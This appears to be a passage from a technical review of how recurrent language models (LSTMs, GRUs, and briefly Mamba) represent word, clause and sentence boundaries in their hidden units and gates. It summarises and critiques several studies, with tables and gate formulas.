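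### Networks that never see a space

Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, did this on a much larger scale. They trained LSTMs on the English (2.3 billion words), German (819 million) and Italian (463 million) Wikipedias, after converting all letters to lower case and deleting the spaces. They kept the punctuation because they reasoned that it plays a similar role to pauses and intonation in speech. Commas and full stops therefore still marked the ends of some words, but most word boundaries were unmarked. For comparison, they trained simple recurrent networks without gates on the same text.

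Character-level LSTMs distinguish real words from invented ones about equally well whether or not their training text has spaces. Nguyen and colleagues trained them on the text of audiobooks, with and without spaces, and compared the probabilities they gave to real words and invented lookalikes ("brick" and "blick"). The network trained with spaces gave the real word a higher probability in 93.8% of pairs, and the one trained without them did so in 93.7%. Removing the spaces lowered accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from 63.0% to 60.6%. Using spaces placed by an algorithm, often wrongly, lowered accuracy on the word pairs to 84.8%, so wrong boundaries did more harm than missing ones. The word test marked the beginning and end of each string, so it tested knowledge of words but not the ability to find them in running text.

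To look for units that tracked word boundaries, Hahn and Baroni drew 10,000 random positions from the training text, half on the last letter of a word and half elsewhere. They calculated how strongly each hidden unit's activation correlated with word ends. A few units had high correlations, up to 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian, far above the roughly 0.04 that the best of several thousand unrelated units would reach by chance. In the networks without gates, the best units reached 0.40 in English and 0.46 in the other two languages.

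Hahn and Baroni call these units "specialised", but whether they count as dedicated boundary detectors depends on how strong a correlation one requires. A correlation of 0.58 means that word ends account for about a third of the variation in the unit's activation. In an early version of the analysis, Hahn and Baroni accepted only units with a correlation of at least 0.70 and found none. They looked again after a reviewer encouraged them to.

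They next trained two kinds of probe. One used only the best unit and learned a single threshold above which to mark a boundary. The other used all the activations in the hidden layer. In the first test, they trained the probes on 1,000 characters of ordinary text without spaces and scored them on a million more. In the second, no test word had appeared in the probe's training examples, and half of the positions were word ends, so guessing would be right half the time.

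| Test | LSTM, one unit | LSTM, full layer | No gates, one unit | No gates, full layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running text, F1: English | 87.7 | 93.0 | 65.6 | 90.5 |
| Running text, F1: German | 86.6 | 91.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
| Running text, F1: Italian | 85.6 | 92.2 | 71.3 | 91.5 |
| New words, accuracy: English | 77.5 | 90.0 | 65.9 | 76.8 |
| New words, accuracy: German | 80.8 | 79.7 | 67.0 | 75.8 |
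| New words, accuracy: Italian | 75.5 | 82.9 | 71.4 | 75.9 |

On running text, one LSTM unit does nearly as well as the whole layer. On new English words, the single unit scores 77.5% and the full layer 90.0%, so a good deal of the boundary information lies in other units. The German unit slightly outperforms the full layer, probably because a probe with a thousand or more weights is hard to fit with only 1,000 examples.

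The "new" words were new to the probe, but the language model had most likely seen nearly all of them in training. A probe that consists of one threshold cannot memorise words, so the second test must be harder for some other reason. The most likely reason is that the probe's training examples included the most common words, such as "the" and "of", which left rarer ones for the test.

A detector that is right at 77.5% of positions when half of them are word ends would have an F1 of at most about 71 on running text if it were no more accurate there. It would reach that score by finding 55% of the word ends with no false alarms. The English unit scored 87.7, so it must be considerably more accurate on ordinary text, which consists largely of very common words, than on the words in the second test. A unit that had mainly learned to recognise the endings of a few hundred frequent words would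 produce this pattern.

### Split compounds and undivided phrases

The single-unit probe's mistakes help show what the unit responds to. Hahn and Baroni examined the most frequent ones in German, which has many long compound words.

The words that the probe failed to separate were usually ones that often occur together. Of the 30 most common cases, 24 were sequences of grammatical words or other very frequent items, such as "bis zu" ("up to") and "je nach" ("depending on"). Three were city names, such as "Los Angeles". The last three joined "Bau" ("building") to the word for "of" or "of the" that usually follows it. The Italian unit similarly showed no peaks inside "Sommo Pontefice", a title of the Pope. These results on real text fit Elman's expectation, from almost thirty years earlier, that frequent sequences would look like single units.

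The probe also marked boundaries inside words, mostly next to pieces that recur in many words. It separated "haupt" ("main"), which begins "Hauptstadt" ("capital") and "Hauptbahnhof" ("main station"), and "Land", which ends "Deutschland", as well as prefixes like "auf" and suffixes like "-lich". A German speaker would accept many of these divisions. Others resulted from chance resemblances. The probe separated "sie" ("she") from the rest of "sieben" ("seven"), and it often separated "-chaft" instead of the full suffix "-schaft".

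Some of these mistakes are unavoidable for a network that reads from left to right. In a plot of the English unit, the activation rises after "but" in the surname Buttrich. A human reader who saw the text one letter at a time would also guess that a word had ended there.

Hahn and Baroni conclude that the unit tracks several kinds of salient linguistic boundaries, of which word boundaries are the most common. The errors also fit a simpler explanation, that the unit's activation rises with the model's uncertainty about the next letter. Frequent strings of letters tend to be followed by many different letters, whether they are words, parts of compounds or suffixes. Such a unit would therefore peak after "haupt" and "but" and stay low inside "Los Angeles". Hahn and Baroni do not report the correlation between the unit's activation and the entropy of the model's next-letter predictions. A high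 correlation would mean that the unit encodes Elman's cue.

The unit would still be interesting, because the network would have learned to represent its own uncertainty in one place. But it would be evidence that the network tracks uncertainty rather than words. A detector of uncertainty finds words only to the extent that the two coincide, and Kawakami and colleagues found that they coincide quite loosely in adult text.

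### Hidden activations and gates

All of these measurements are of hidden activations, not gates. The activations of the word unit and the boundary units can rise on the last letter of a word without any change in the forget gate. Neither Kementchedjhieva and Lopez nor Hahn and Baroni examined whether the gates or the cell contents caused the peaks.

Hahn and Baroni's results for networks without gates make it even harder to draw a conclusion about gating. Given the full layer as input, the probe reached an F1 of between 85.0 and 91.5 on these networks, at most seven points below the LSTMs, so a network can encode word boundaries without gates. The two kinds of network differ mainly in how many units the probe needs. With a single LSTM unit, it scored between 85.6 and 87.7, but with the best single unit from the networks without gates, it scored between 65.6 and 71.3.

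This is limited evidence that gates help a network concentrate boundary information in one unit, because the networks also differed in prediction error and size. Hahn and Baroni stopped all training after 72 hours, when the networks without gates were much worse at predicting the next character. In English, their error was 2.08 bits per character, compared with 1.62 for the LSTM. Their layers were also twice as wide, with 2,048 units instead of 1,024, so the information could be spread across more units. A fairer test would compare networks of the same size at the same level of prediction error.

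The LSTM's advantage is much larger in tasks that depend on earlier words. In one, the network had to choose which of five words best filled a gap in a sentence. After training on nineteenth-century novels without spaces, the LSTM was right 59.0% of the time, while the network without gates was right 24.0% of the time, barely better than guessing. That network had encoded boundaries fairly well in the other experiments, so it probably lacked the ability to keep information across many letters. The same difference in training may also have widened the LSTM's lead here.

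A boundary unit could still control the gates, because every gate receives the hidden activations from the previous step. Suppose a forget gate in another unit has a bias of 4.6 and a weight of −8 on the boundary unit, with all other inputs at zero. While the boundary unit is at 0, the forget gate is at $\sigma(4.6) = 0.99$ and its cell keeps 99% of its content. When the boundary unit reaches 0.9 on the last letter of a word, the gate falls to $\sigma(-2.6) = 0.07$ on the next letter, and the cell loses 93% of its content as the new word begins. In "thecatsat", the boundary unit would rise on the "e" and the other cell would clear on the "c".

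This is a plausible way for an LSTM to reset its memory between words without seeing a space, but nobody has shown that Hahn and Baroni's networks work like this. It would be fairly easy to check, since they released their trained models. Large negative weights from the boundary unit to the forget gates, in the matrix $U_f$, would support the idea. A more direct test would be to set the boundary unit to zero and record the forget gates. If the gates then stopped falling at the starts of words, the unit would be controlling the resets.

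### Output gates at spaces

In *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018) recorded gate values in a character-level model, but only for the output gate. They trained a network with three layers of 512 units on *War and Peace*, with the spaces left in. They then ran part of the novel through it and saved the third layer's hidden activations and output gate values at each step.

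They then clustered the steps, separately for hidden activations and output gates. The clustering algorithm groups steps whose 512 values are similar and leaves out steps that fit nowhere. When they included all characters, many clusters reflected spelling. One cluster of hidden activations contained letters that an "h" often follows, like the "t" in "with" and the "c" in "which". Spaces clustered by the word before them. One cluster contained the spaces after "he", "she" and "who", and another contained the spaces after certain prepositions. The output gates gave similar clusters.

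A second analysis covered only spaces and line breaks from the first 250,000 characters. The output gates formed 77 clusters and the hidden activations formed 70. Most clusters of both kinds contained one or two words or depended on the punctuation before the space. In the rest, the output gates followed spelling more closely than the hidden activations did. One output-gate cluster was almost all nouns in "-er", such as "father", "daughter" and "laughter", and another was almost all nouns in "-ion". The hidden activations put most modal verbs together, including "will", "might" and "could". The output gates grouped "would" with "could" and "should", "don't" with "won't" and "can't", and "will" with the non-modal "still".

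The current character is practically the same at all of these steps, so the differences between the gate values must come from the preceding text. These gates therefore respond to context. Much of that context could be very recent, since a gate that depended on the last three or four letters would separate "father" from "conversation". Both sets of clusters also distinguished the "'s" in possessives from the "'s" in "it's" and "that's", which looks more like grammar. But the contracted "'s" follows a small number of short words, so the letters before the apostrophe may be enough here too.

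Hiebert and colleagues suggest that the output gate selects the parts of the memory that matter for the next prediction. At a space, the network predicts the first letter of a new word, and the kind of word that came before helps with this. Selecting that information is a different function from marking a boundary. The second analysis covers only steps at a boundary, so its clusters show how the gates differ from one boundary to another but cannot show whether the gates change when a word ends. In the first analysis, spaces do form their own clusters, but the space character is the network's input at those steps, so a gate can respond to it directly.

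Output gates also have no effect on what a cell keeps. A reset between words would have to show in the forget gates, and none of these studies of character-level models recorded them.

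## Clause and word boundaries in translation and poetry models

If a network clears its memory at the end of a linguistic unit, its forget gate values should fall there. Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, found low forget gate values at clause boundaries in a German-to-English translation network, though they had changed the training to push the gates towards 0 or 1. Yi, Li and Sun (2016), in *Generating Chinese Classical Poems with RNN Encoder-Decoder*, looked for word boundaries in the gates of a GRU that composes poems in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Both studies averaged each type of gate over a layer, as Wang and colleagues did for speech, and compared the average with the text.

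### Adding noise to the gates

In practice, many LSTM gate values lie well between 0 and 1, although people often describe the gates as switches that open or close. One way to sharpen the gates is to make the sigmoid steeper by dividing its input by a temperature $\tau$ below 1. But dividing by 0.2 is the same as multiplying all the gate's weights by 5, and training can shrink the weights again.

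Li and colleagues instead add random noise inside the sigmoid during training:

$$G(\alpha, \tau) = \sigma\left(\frac{\alpha + \log u - \log(1-u)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weighted sum that an ordinary LSTM gate passes directly to the sigmoid, and $u$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each gate at each step.

The noise makes middling gate values unreliable. Without noise, a gate with $\alpha = 0$ has a value of 0.5. With noise and a temperature of 0.9, which Li and colleagues used throughout, the same gate has a value of 0.08 if $u$ is 0.1 and 0.92 if $u$ is 0.9. A gate with $\alpha = 4$, which has a value of 0.98 without noise, only varies between 0.88 and 0.999 for the same two draws. For a gate to behave predictably, the network therefore has to learn a strongly positive or negative $\alpha$.

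At this setting, nearly all of the change to the gates comes from the noise, because dividing by 0.9 hardly changes the sigmoid. Li and colleagues say that the temperature made little difference to their results. According to their code page, *g2 lstm*, each gate received noise with a probability of only 0.2, so most gates worked normally at any given step.

They applied the method to the input and forget gates. When they also applied it to the output gates, performance fell, which they attribute to those gates' need for finer distinctions.

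### Effects on performance and gate values

Restricting the gates in this way did not make the networks worse. The table compares ordinary training, a steeper sigmoid with a temperature of 0.2, and training with noise. The perplexity figures are for word-level language models on the Penn Treebank. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation, so higher is better.

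| Training | Perplexity | BLEU, German to English | BLEU, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3 | 31.00 | 21.89 |
| Steeper sigmoid | 57.5 | 29.73 | 21.64 |
| Noise in the gates | 56.1 | 31.95 | 22.43 |

The gains from noise are small, and Li and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs. But the results at least suggest that a network can translate and predict text about as well with gates near 0 or 1 as with gates at intermediate values.

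Li and colleagues fed 10,000 German–English sentence pairs from the training set into both versions of the translation network. They recorded the value of every input and forget gate in the first layer of the decoder, the half of the network that writes the English sentence. In the ordinary LSTM, the values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. In the modified one, input gate values clustered near 1, and forget gate values near 0 and near 1.

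The ordinary network's intermediate gate values still mattered for translation, even if they are hard for a person to interpret. Li and colleagues rounded each weight in the input and forget gates to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The ordinary network's BLEU for German to English fell from 31.00 to 21.97, while the modified network's fell only from 31.95 to 31.44. The ordinary network evidently relied on finer gate settings than five weight values allow.

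Gates near 0 or 1 also make a layer's average easier to interpret. If every forget gate is close to one of these values, an average of 0.3 means that about 70% of the cells have dropped their content and the rest have kept it. In an ordinary layer, the same average could mean that every cell has kept 30% of its content.

### Low forget gates at clause boundaries

Li and colleagues then plotted the average input and forget gate values for each English word in sentences they chose. In the modified network, the words with low forget gates were mostly function words, such as conjunctions, along with punctuation marks and words at clause boundaries. The input gates stayed high for every word, so the network reset its memory where the forget gates were low. Li and colleagues conclude that their training method makes the network forget at boundaries within sentences.

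For the ordinary LSTM, they comment only on the input gates, whose average sometimes fell below 0.5 even for an important word like "wrong". They suggest this leads to bad translations. They do not describe the ordinary LSTM's forget gates on these sentences, so the written comparison does not show whether it already reset at clause boundaries before the change in training.

The larger problem is that a few chosen sentences cannot show how often the pattern occurs. Li and colleagues calculated the distribution of gate values over 10,000 sentence pairs but did not measure how well low forget gates match annotated clause boundaries. *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM* (2015) reports both examples and overall averages for a network trained on human labels to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In three examples, the network's input gates were lower for stop words (common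 words such as articles and prepositions) than for nouns and verbs. Overall, the average was 0.287 for stop words and 0.347 for other words, with standard deviations of 0.084 and 0.116. This difference is modest. If both sets of values follow a bell curve, a random content word has a higher gate value than a random stop word only about two times in three.

Even if a forget gate scored well against clause boundaries, it might only be reacting to commas and conjunctions in the text, which requires no knowledge of clauses. The match would then be as unsurprising as the one Wu and King found in speech synthesis, where the input identified the phonemes. Detecting clauses from punctuation is even easier here because the decoder works from the German sentence, and German spelling rules require a comma between a main clause and a subordinate one.

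Comparing different uses of the same word would help here. The word "and" joins two clauses in "she sang and he danced" but two nouns in "bread and butter". A gate that falls equally in both cases is responding to the word. If it falls only in the first, it must be using context. Clauses that begin without a comma or conjunction, as in "I think he left", would be another useful test.

A gate can also be low at a boundary for a reason other than clearing memory. *Inducing Grammars with and for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes a translation network with an extra gate that controls how much information about the source sentence's grammar reaches the decoder. The gate was most open when the decoder was about to write a verb and least open when it was about to end the sentence, probably because choosing the end marker requires little grammatical information.

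In slides for a conference talk, Li and colleagues illustrate forgetting with the sentence "I once left, but now I am back". They explain that the forget gates should close at "but", which begins a clause, and at "back", which doesn't begin one but makes the information from "left" out of date. The example describes how they want gates to behave and is not a recording from a network. A network that worked this way would respond to meaning as well as clause boundaries, so its forget gates would sometimes be low within clauses too.

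### Whether ordinary gates contain the same pattern

The readable pattern appeared in a network trained with noise, which moved its gates towards 0 and 1. The ordinary LSTM may already have had a weak version of the pattern that the noise strengthened, or the noise may have led the network to manage its memory differently.

The even spread of ordinary gate values does not show whether the gates track clause boundaries, because a histogram discards the order of the values. For example, a forget gate that stayed at 0.6 on most words and fell to 0.4 on every comma would follow the commas perfectly, but its values would look unremarkable in a histogram. Correlating each gate's values with the clause boundaries could reveal such a pattern.

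However, such a small dip would do little to separate one clause from the next. A cell whose forget gate stays near 0.5 loses almost all its content within a few words anyway, often before the clause ends. A reset matters most for a cell that would otherwise have kept its content, and the modified network has many more forget gates near 1.

Ordinary gates may also stay at middle values because they are hard to train toward 0 or 1. Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2019) give two reasons in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks*. With standard starting weights, gates begin near 0.5. The signal that adjusts a gate's weights also weakens as the gate approaches 0 or 1, because it is proportional to $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the gate's value. This product is 0.25 for a gate at 0.5 and about 0.01 for one at 0.99.

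To get around this, Gu and colleagues add a second gate $r$ that adjusts the forget gate:

$$g = r\,(1-(1-f)^2) + (1-r)\,f^2$$

If $f$ is 0.9, the adjusted gate $g$ can take any value from 0.81 to 0.99, so the network can reach 0.99 without raising $f$ that high. With this change and more varied starting values, LSTMs developed nearly binary gates and solved artificial memory problems that were extremely difficult for ordinary LSTMs. A network with intermediate gate values might therefore still benefit from nearly binary ones. Not all gates in ordinary LSTMs take intermediate values, since Karpathy and colleagues found many forget gates close to 1 in their character-level models.

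### Word boundaries in Chinese poems

Yi and colleagues' poetry network has ordinary GRU gates and composes classical Chinese quatrains, which are four-line poems with five or seven characters in each line. Most words in this poetry are one or two characters long. The part of the system that they examined reads one line, a character at a time, and writes the next. They trained it on 999,442 pairs of lines without marking word boundaries, because no effective tool existed for dividing classical Chinese into words.

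In Yi and colleagues' GRU, a high update gate overwrites the old state, and a low reset gate keeps the old state out of the new candidate. A fresh start at a new word would therefore combine a high update gate with a low reset gate. To look for this, they calculated the reset tendency and the update tendency, which are the changes in each gate's layer average from one character to the next. Wang and colleagues made the same calculation.

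They interpret a high reset tendency and a low update tendency as a sign that two neighbouring characters belong to the same word, and the opposite combination as a sign of a boundary between them.

The paper's example is the line 一声秋雁连天远, translated as "The twitter of a wild goose comes from the distant horizon". It begins with two two-character words, 一声 ("one sound") and 秋雁 ("autumn goose"). Made-up gate values for these four characters show how the method works.

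| | 一 | 声 | 秋 | 雁 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reset gate | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Average update gate | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

From 一 to 声, the reset tendency is 0.15 and the update tendency is −0.12, so the two characters belong together. From 声 to 秋, the tendencies are −0.13 and 0.13, which indicates a boundary. From 秋 to 雁, they are 0.14 and −0.11, so these characters form another word. Yi and colleagues say that the tendencies in the real network "roughly" reflected the word boundaries, and the tendencies looked similar for the line the network wrote in reply.

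The evidence consists of this one pair of lines. Yi and colleagues (2017) repeat the analysis in a second version of the paper but don't add a score. Scoring it would take more work than in Hahn and Baroni's experiments, where the original spaces supplied the correct answers, because someone would have to mark the words in a sample of poems by hand. Even a few hundred lines would be far more informative than one pair.

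Position in the line could also explain the match. Seven-character lines traditionally divide into groups of two, two and three characters. A rule that always cuts after the second and fourth characters would find both 一声 and 秋雁 without any information about the characters themselves. A GRU can learn to track its position in such a short line, and its gates could then follow the rhythm of the verse. The two lines' shared metre could also explain the similarity between them.

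Any score would therefore need to be compared with that of this fixed rule. Another test would be to give the network seven random characters that form no words. If the tendencies kept the same shape, they would be due to position.

### Training on pairs

Neither network learned from unlabelled running text alone. When Li and colleagues' decoder predicted the next English word, it also had information from the complete German sentence. Its gates could therefore use clues about clause structure that a language model reading only the English words so far would not have.

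In the poetry system, training adjusts the gates of the GRU that reads the first line only to help the other half of the system write the second line, not to predict the next character. Neighbouring lines often have parallel structures, so treating some pairs of characters as units can also help with this task. The system followed the example line with 万里归帆隔水遥, in which 万里 ("ten thousand miles") is in the same position as 一声, and 归帆 ("returning sails") in the same position as 秋雁.

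Li and colleagues trained ordinary and modified language models on the Penn Treebank, but the gate values they published come from the translation networks. The Penn Treebank has clause structure marked by hand, so researchers could score the forget gates of those two language models directly against clause boundaries.

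## Long-lasting memory cells and the ends of sentences

Sentences in the usual training corpora average more than 20 words, so a character-level model has to retain information for 100 characters or more to track a whole sentence. The forget gate of a cell that did this would stay very close to 1 throughout the sentence and fall at the end. There is good evidence of forget gates that stay high for a long time, but much less evidence of gates that fall when a sentence ends.

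### Gates that stay open

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs with one to three layers on *War and Peace* and on 6.2 million characters of source code from the Linux operating system. They then ran new text through the networks and counted how often each gate's value was near one of its limits, either below 0.1 (left-saturated) or above 0.9 (right-saturated).

Several forget gates were right-saturated at almost every step. Karpathy and colleagues describe the cells with these gates as nearly perfect integrators, which add up their inputs and lose very little. No forget gate was always left-saturated, so every cell had some memory. No output gate stayed open or closed throughout. Karpathy and colleagues struggled to explain why the first-layer gates in every model were unsaturated most of the time.

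These counts show how often a gate closes but not where. Suppose sentences are 100 characters long and a cell tracks the current one. Its forget gate is at 0.999 for 99 characters and 0.05 on the full stop. The gate is right-saturated 99% of the time, so in Karpathy and colleagues' plots it would look almost the same as a gate that never closes. Some of their "nearly perfect integrators" could therefore be cells that clear once per sentence.

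The threshold of 0.9 is also low for a memory that has to last a whole sentence. A gate that stayed at 0.91 would count as permanently right-saturated, but its cell would keep less than a ten-thousandth of its content after 100 characters.

### Cells for quotations and brackets

Karpathy and colleagues also found cells whose values a person could interpret. One turned on inside quotations. In the source code, others turned on inside comments or inside the brackets after the word "if", and one grew stronger as the indentation deepened. The cell described earlier, which decays over each line, tracked line length.

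This long memory also improved the networks' predictions. In the Linux code, a closing brace, "}", ends a block that may have begun hundreds of characters earlier. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a statistical model that used only the last 20 characters. When the opening brace was within that range, the LSTM was only slightly better at predicting the closing one. Its advantage grew as the distance between the braces increased to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

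The quotation cell kept its value for about 230 characters in one example, although training traced each error back through at most 100 characters. No single weight update could therefore have linked the closing quotation mark to the opening one. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter stretches of text and then also work on longer ones. This is plausible because an LSTM uses the same weights at every step, so weights that hold a value steady for 60 characters will usually hold it for another 60.

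*The RNN Homunculus* (2026) describes a similar effect in an artificial memory task. An LSTM trained only on the hard version stayed near chance, but one also trained on shorter dependencies learned the hard version. As it learned, its forget gate activations rose on symbols that carried no information.

However, the pictures of the quotation cell show tanh of the cell value, so they don't show how the cell keeps its content. If it relies on the forget gate alone, the gate must be very close to 1. At 0.99, only a tenth of the content would remain after 230 characters, and at 0.999 about four fifths would. But a cell can also replace what it loses. With a forget gate of 0.9, a cell that holds 2 loses 0.2 at each step, and it stays at 2 if the input gate and candidate add 0.2 back. The unit's hidden activation feeds into its candidate, so the cell could maintain its value this way until a closing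 quotation mark arrives. For this reason, *The RNN Homunculus* warns that the average forget gate does not determine whether an LSTM preserves its state.

Quotation marks and brackets are also visible characters, so the network has to learn to remember the opening mark but does not have to infer where a quotation starts or ends. When a quotation contains several sentences, the cell must keep its value through every full stop inside it. The quotation cell is good evidence that LSTMs learn to hold information for a long time, but not that they release it when a sentence ends.

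### What remains after a full stop

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, tested sentence ends more directly. They mainly studied a word-by-word LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) had trained on Wikipedia for *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. Chien and colleagues ran this network on sentences from Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* and measured how long earlier words affected each unit in the second layer.

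The experiment used 77 long sentences with ", and" in the middle. The network read each sentence with its original first part, then with that part replaced by each of 30 random passages from the novel. The second part stayed the same, so any difference in a unit's activation there had to come from the earlier words. A unit's time scale is roughly the number of words this difference takes to halve.

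About 70% of the units had a time scale of less than three words, and about 13% had a time scale of more than seven words. In a few units, a large difference remained after 20 words.

Chien and colleagues repeated the test with 100 pairs of consecutive sentences, replacing the whole first sentence. This time most units had a time scale near zero. They conclude that the LSTM's units tend to "reset" their representation of the context at the beginning of a sentence.

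Another of their tests suggests that a full stop matters more than a clause boundary. They replaced the first 15 words of long sentences, regardless of where the clauses ended, and found time scales similar to those measured at ", and" (correlation 0.83). The network therefore seems to treat ", and" much like any other point in a sentence, while a full stop removes most of the influence of the words before it.

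But most units forget quickly even within a sentence, so it is not very surprising that the previous sentence has little influence on most of them. The 13% with long time scales are more informative, but Chien and colleagues do not report how many of those reset.

They also measured activations rather than gates. The forget gates may have cleared the cells at the full stop, or the output gates may have closed while the cells kept their content.

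Chien and colleagues examined the weights that lead from hidden units to the input and forget gates. Units with longer time scales tended to have more strong weights of this kind (a correlation of 0.31). Other researchers had already linked the unit with the most strong weights to the grammatical structure of sentences. Long-lasting units are therefore well placed to control when other cells clear, but the weights alone do not show that this happens at full stops. The pattern did not appear in a GRU or in a smaller LSTM with 100 units per layer.

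An ablation provides some evidence that units carry useful content through to the end of a sentence. Chien and colleagues switched off ten long-lasting units, which they call integrators. This did less harm than switching off ten random units across all words, but more harm on the last word of each sentence, where the difference was small, at about a third of a standard deviation. We would expect this pattern from units that accumulate content over a sentence, because information from early in a sentence is most likely to matter near its end.

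### Why the order of the sentences matters

The reset may result from how Gulordava and colleagues prepared their training text. They took 90 million words from Wikipedia and shuffled the sentences, so each sentence was usually unrelated to the one before it.

In shuffled text, remembering the previous sentence makes predictions worse. Suppose a sentence about a river leaves a trace in memory that makes words such as "flows" and "tributary" more likely. In an ordinary article, the next sentence is often about the same river, so the trace might raise the probability of the correct word from 0.01 to 0.02, which lowers the penalty from 4.6 to 3.9. In shuffled text, the next sentence might be about a tennis player. The extra probability given to river words comes from other words, so the probability of the correct word might drop from 0.01 to 0.008, which raises the penalty from 4.6 to 4.8. Over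 millions of sentences, training would favour weights that clear the trace at the full stop.

Chien and colleagues used a novel for the full-stop test because the matching Wikipedia test set consists of unrelated sentences. They do not link the unrelated sentences to the reset, so that link is an inference, but it fits the results with the artificial grammar strings described earlier. Those strings were also unrelated to one another, and several forget gates learned to close when a string ended.

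Some experimenters instead feed in sentences separately and set the network's state to zero before each one. The gates then don't need to learn a reset, because the experimenter has already cleared the state. If such a network is later given two sentences in a row, we can learn little from its behaviour at the full stop, because no content carried over from one sentence to the next during training.

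When an LSTM is trained on continuous text in its original order, the best strategy is probably to reset only part of its memory at the end of each sentence. The sentence's topic is often still useful after it ends, but whether its subject was plural rarely is. We would therefore expect some forget gates to fall at full stops and others to stay open, and an average over the layer could hide both patterns. Researchers could test how much this depends on sentence order by training two identical LSTMs on the same sentences, one with the order intact and one with it shuffled, and comparing their forget gates at full stops.

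### How far back networks use running text

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, studied word-by-word LSTMs trained on running text from the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At test time they gave the network only the most recent words and increased the number until perplexity was within about 1% of its value with the full text. This took 150 words for the Penn Treebank, or about seven sentences at an average of 20.9 words each, and 250 words for WikiText-2, or about ten sentences at an average of 23.7.

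These networks therefore carry information across many full stops. If sentence order matters, we would expect this contrast with the reset that Chien and colleagues found, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Khandelwal and colleagues measured the quality of the predictions, which a few long-lasting units could improve even if most units reset.

The networks use different information from nearby words than from distant ones. When Khandelwal and colleagues shuffled the words within a 20-word stretch, predictions got much worse if the stretch was the most recent one and hardly changed if it was further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 words back had no effect. But replacing those distant words with random text raised the error, so the network still had some record of which words had occurred. Beyond about 20 words back, removing content words such as nouns and verbs made predictions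 noticeably worse, but removing function words did not.

Khandelwal and colleagues counted words back from the one being predicted, so a stretch of 20 words, about the length of a sentence, can begin or end anywhere in a sentence. Their results would look the same whether the network drops word order and grammar when a sentence ends, keeping only the topic, or gradually loses detail with distance. A better test would be to shuffle words at a fixed distance, such as six to ten words back, and compare cases with and without a full stop between the shuffled words and the predicted word. If the network clears word order at full stops, shuffling should do less harm when there is a full stop in between.

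### Time scales from the forget gates

Mahto and colleagues measured the forget gates directly, in an LSTM with the same design as the one Khandelwal and colleagues used. They converted each unit's average forget gate into a time scale with the formula given earlier. In the model trained on the Penn Treebank, the time scales ranged from 0 to 150 words, and more than 90% were below 10.

A time scale of 10 words corresponds to an average forget gate value of about 0.905. If the gate stays at that value, a cell keeps only 12% of its content over a 21-word sentence. Most cells in this network therefore seem to lose the beginning of a typical sentence before the sentence ends, even without a reset there.

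A cell devoted to the current sentence might keep its forget gate at 0.99 for 20 words and drop it to 0.01 on the word or mark that ends the sentence. Its average would then be 0.943 and its time scale 17 words. Fewer than one unit in ten had a time scale above 10, so at most a small minority can work like this on sentences of average length. But a tenth of the network's 2,700 units is still 270, which could be enough to explain how the network uses 150 words of context. Units can also pass information to one another through their hidden activations, which the formula leaves out.

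The time scales depend strongly on the training text. Mahto and colleagues generated an artificial version of the Penn Treebank in which each word depended only on the word before it. After training on this text, the units' time scales clustered around half a word, which corresponds to an average forget gate of 0.14. This shows that an LSTM learns to forget quickly when older words are useless, which supports the idea that shuffling sentences changes the gates.

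For natural text, Mahto and colleagues tried setting the time scales in advance. In English, the statistical connection between two words weakens roughly as a power of the distance $t$ between them, $t^{-d}$. Over long distances this is much slower than the exponential decay of a single cell, but a mixture of cells with different time scales $T$ can match it:

$$t^{-d} \propto \int_0^\infty P(T)\,e^{-t/T}\,dT$$

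Here $P(T)$ is the distribution of time scales across the units. The solution is an inverse gamma distribution, which has many short time scales and a few very long ones. To give a unit the time scale $T$, they set its forget gate bias to

$$b_f = -\log\left(e^{1/T} - 1\right)$$

and kept it fixed during training. A time scale of 100 words requires a bias of 4.6, for example. They gave the input gate the opposite bias, so that cells that keep more of their old content take in less that is new. In the first layer, all units had a time scale of three or four words. In the second, 80% had time scales below 20 words and the rest ranged into the thousands. The third layer learned its biases as usual.

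The change lowered perplexity from 61.4 to 59.7 on the Penn Treebank and from 69.9 to 68.1 on WikiText-2, with similar gains over five training runs. Most of the benefit was for rare words. Khandelwal and colleagues had found that predicting infrequent words requires more than 200 words of context, so the extra long-lasting units probably help by carrying a text's topic from one sentence to the next. Ordinary training had apparently produced fewer of these units than the network could use.

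A gate with a fixed bias could still close at the end of each sentence, because training adjusts its other weights and could give the full stop a large negative weight. Mahto and colleagues plotted the forget gates over one test sentence, and those with an assigned time scale of about 362 words stayed near 1 at every word. But the plot averages groups of ten units, so if one gate in a group closed completely while the others stayed open, the average would fall by only about 0.1. Mahto and colleagues do not compare gate values at the ends of sentences with those elsewhere.

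### Newer recurrent models

Several newer language models, including xLSTM (an extended LSTM), Mamba, gated linear attention and the Forgetting Transformer, also use gates to control how quickly they forget. I found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures the gates in these four at punctuation or sentence ends.

At each step, Mamba multiplies its recurrent state by $e^{\Delta_t A}$, where the gate $\Delta_t$ depends on the current input and $A$ is learned. If $A$ is −1, the state keeps 99% of its content when $\Delta_t$ is 0.01 and 5% when it is 3. The same gate controls how much new content the model adds, so a high value both clears the state and writes to it.

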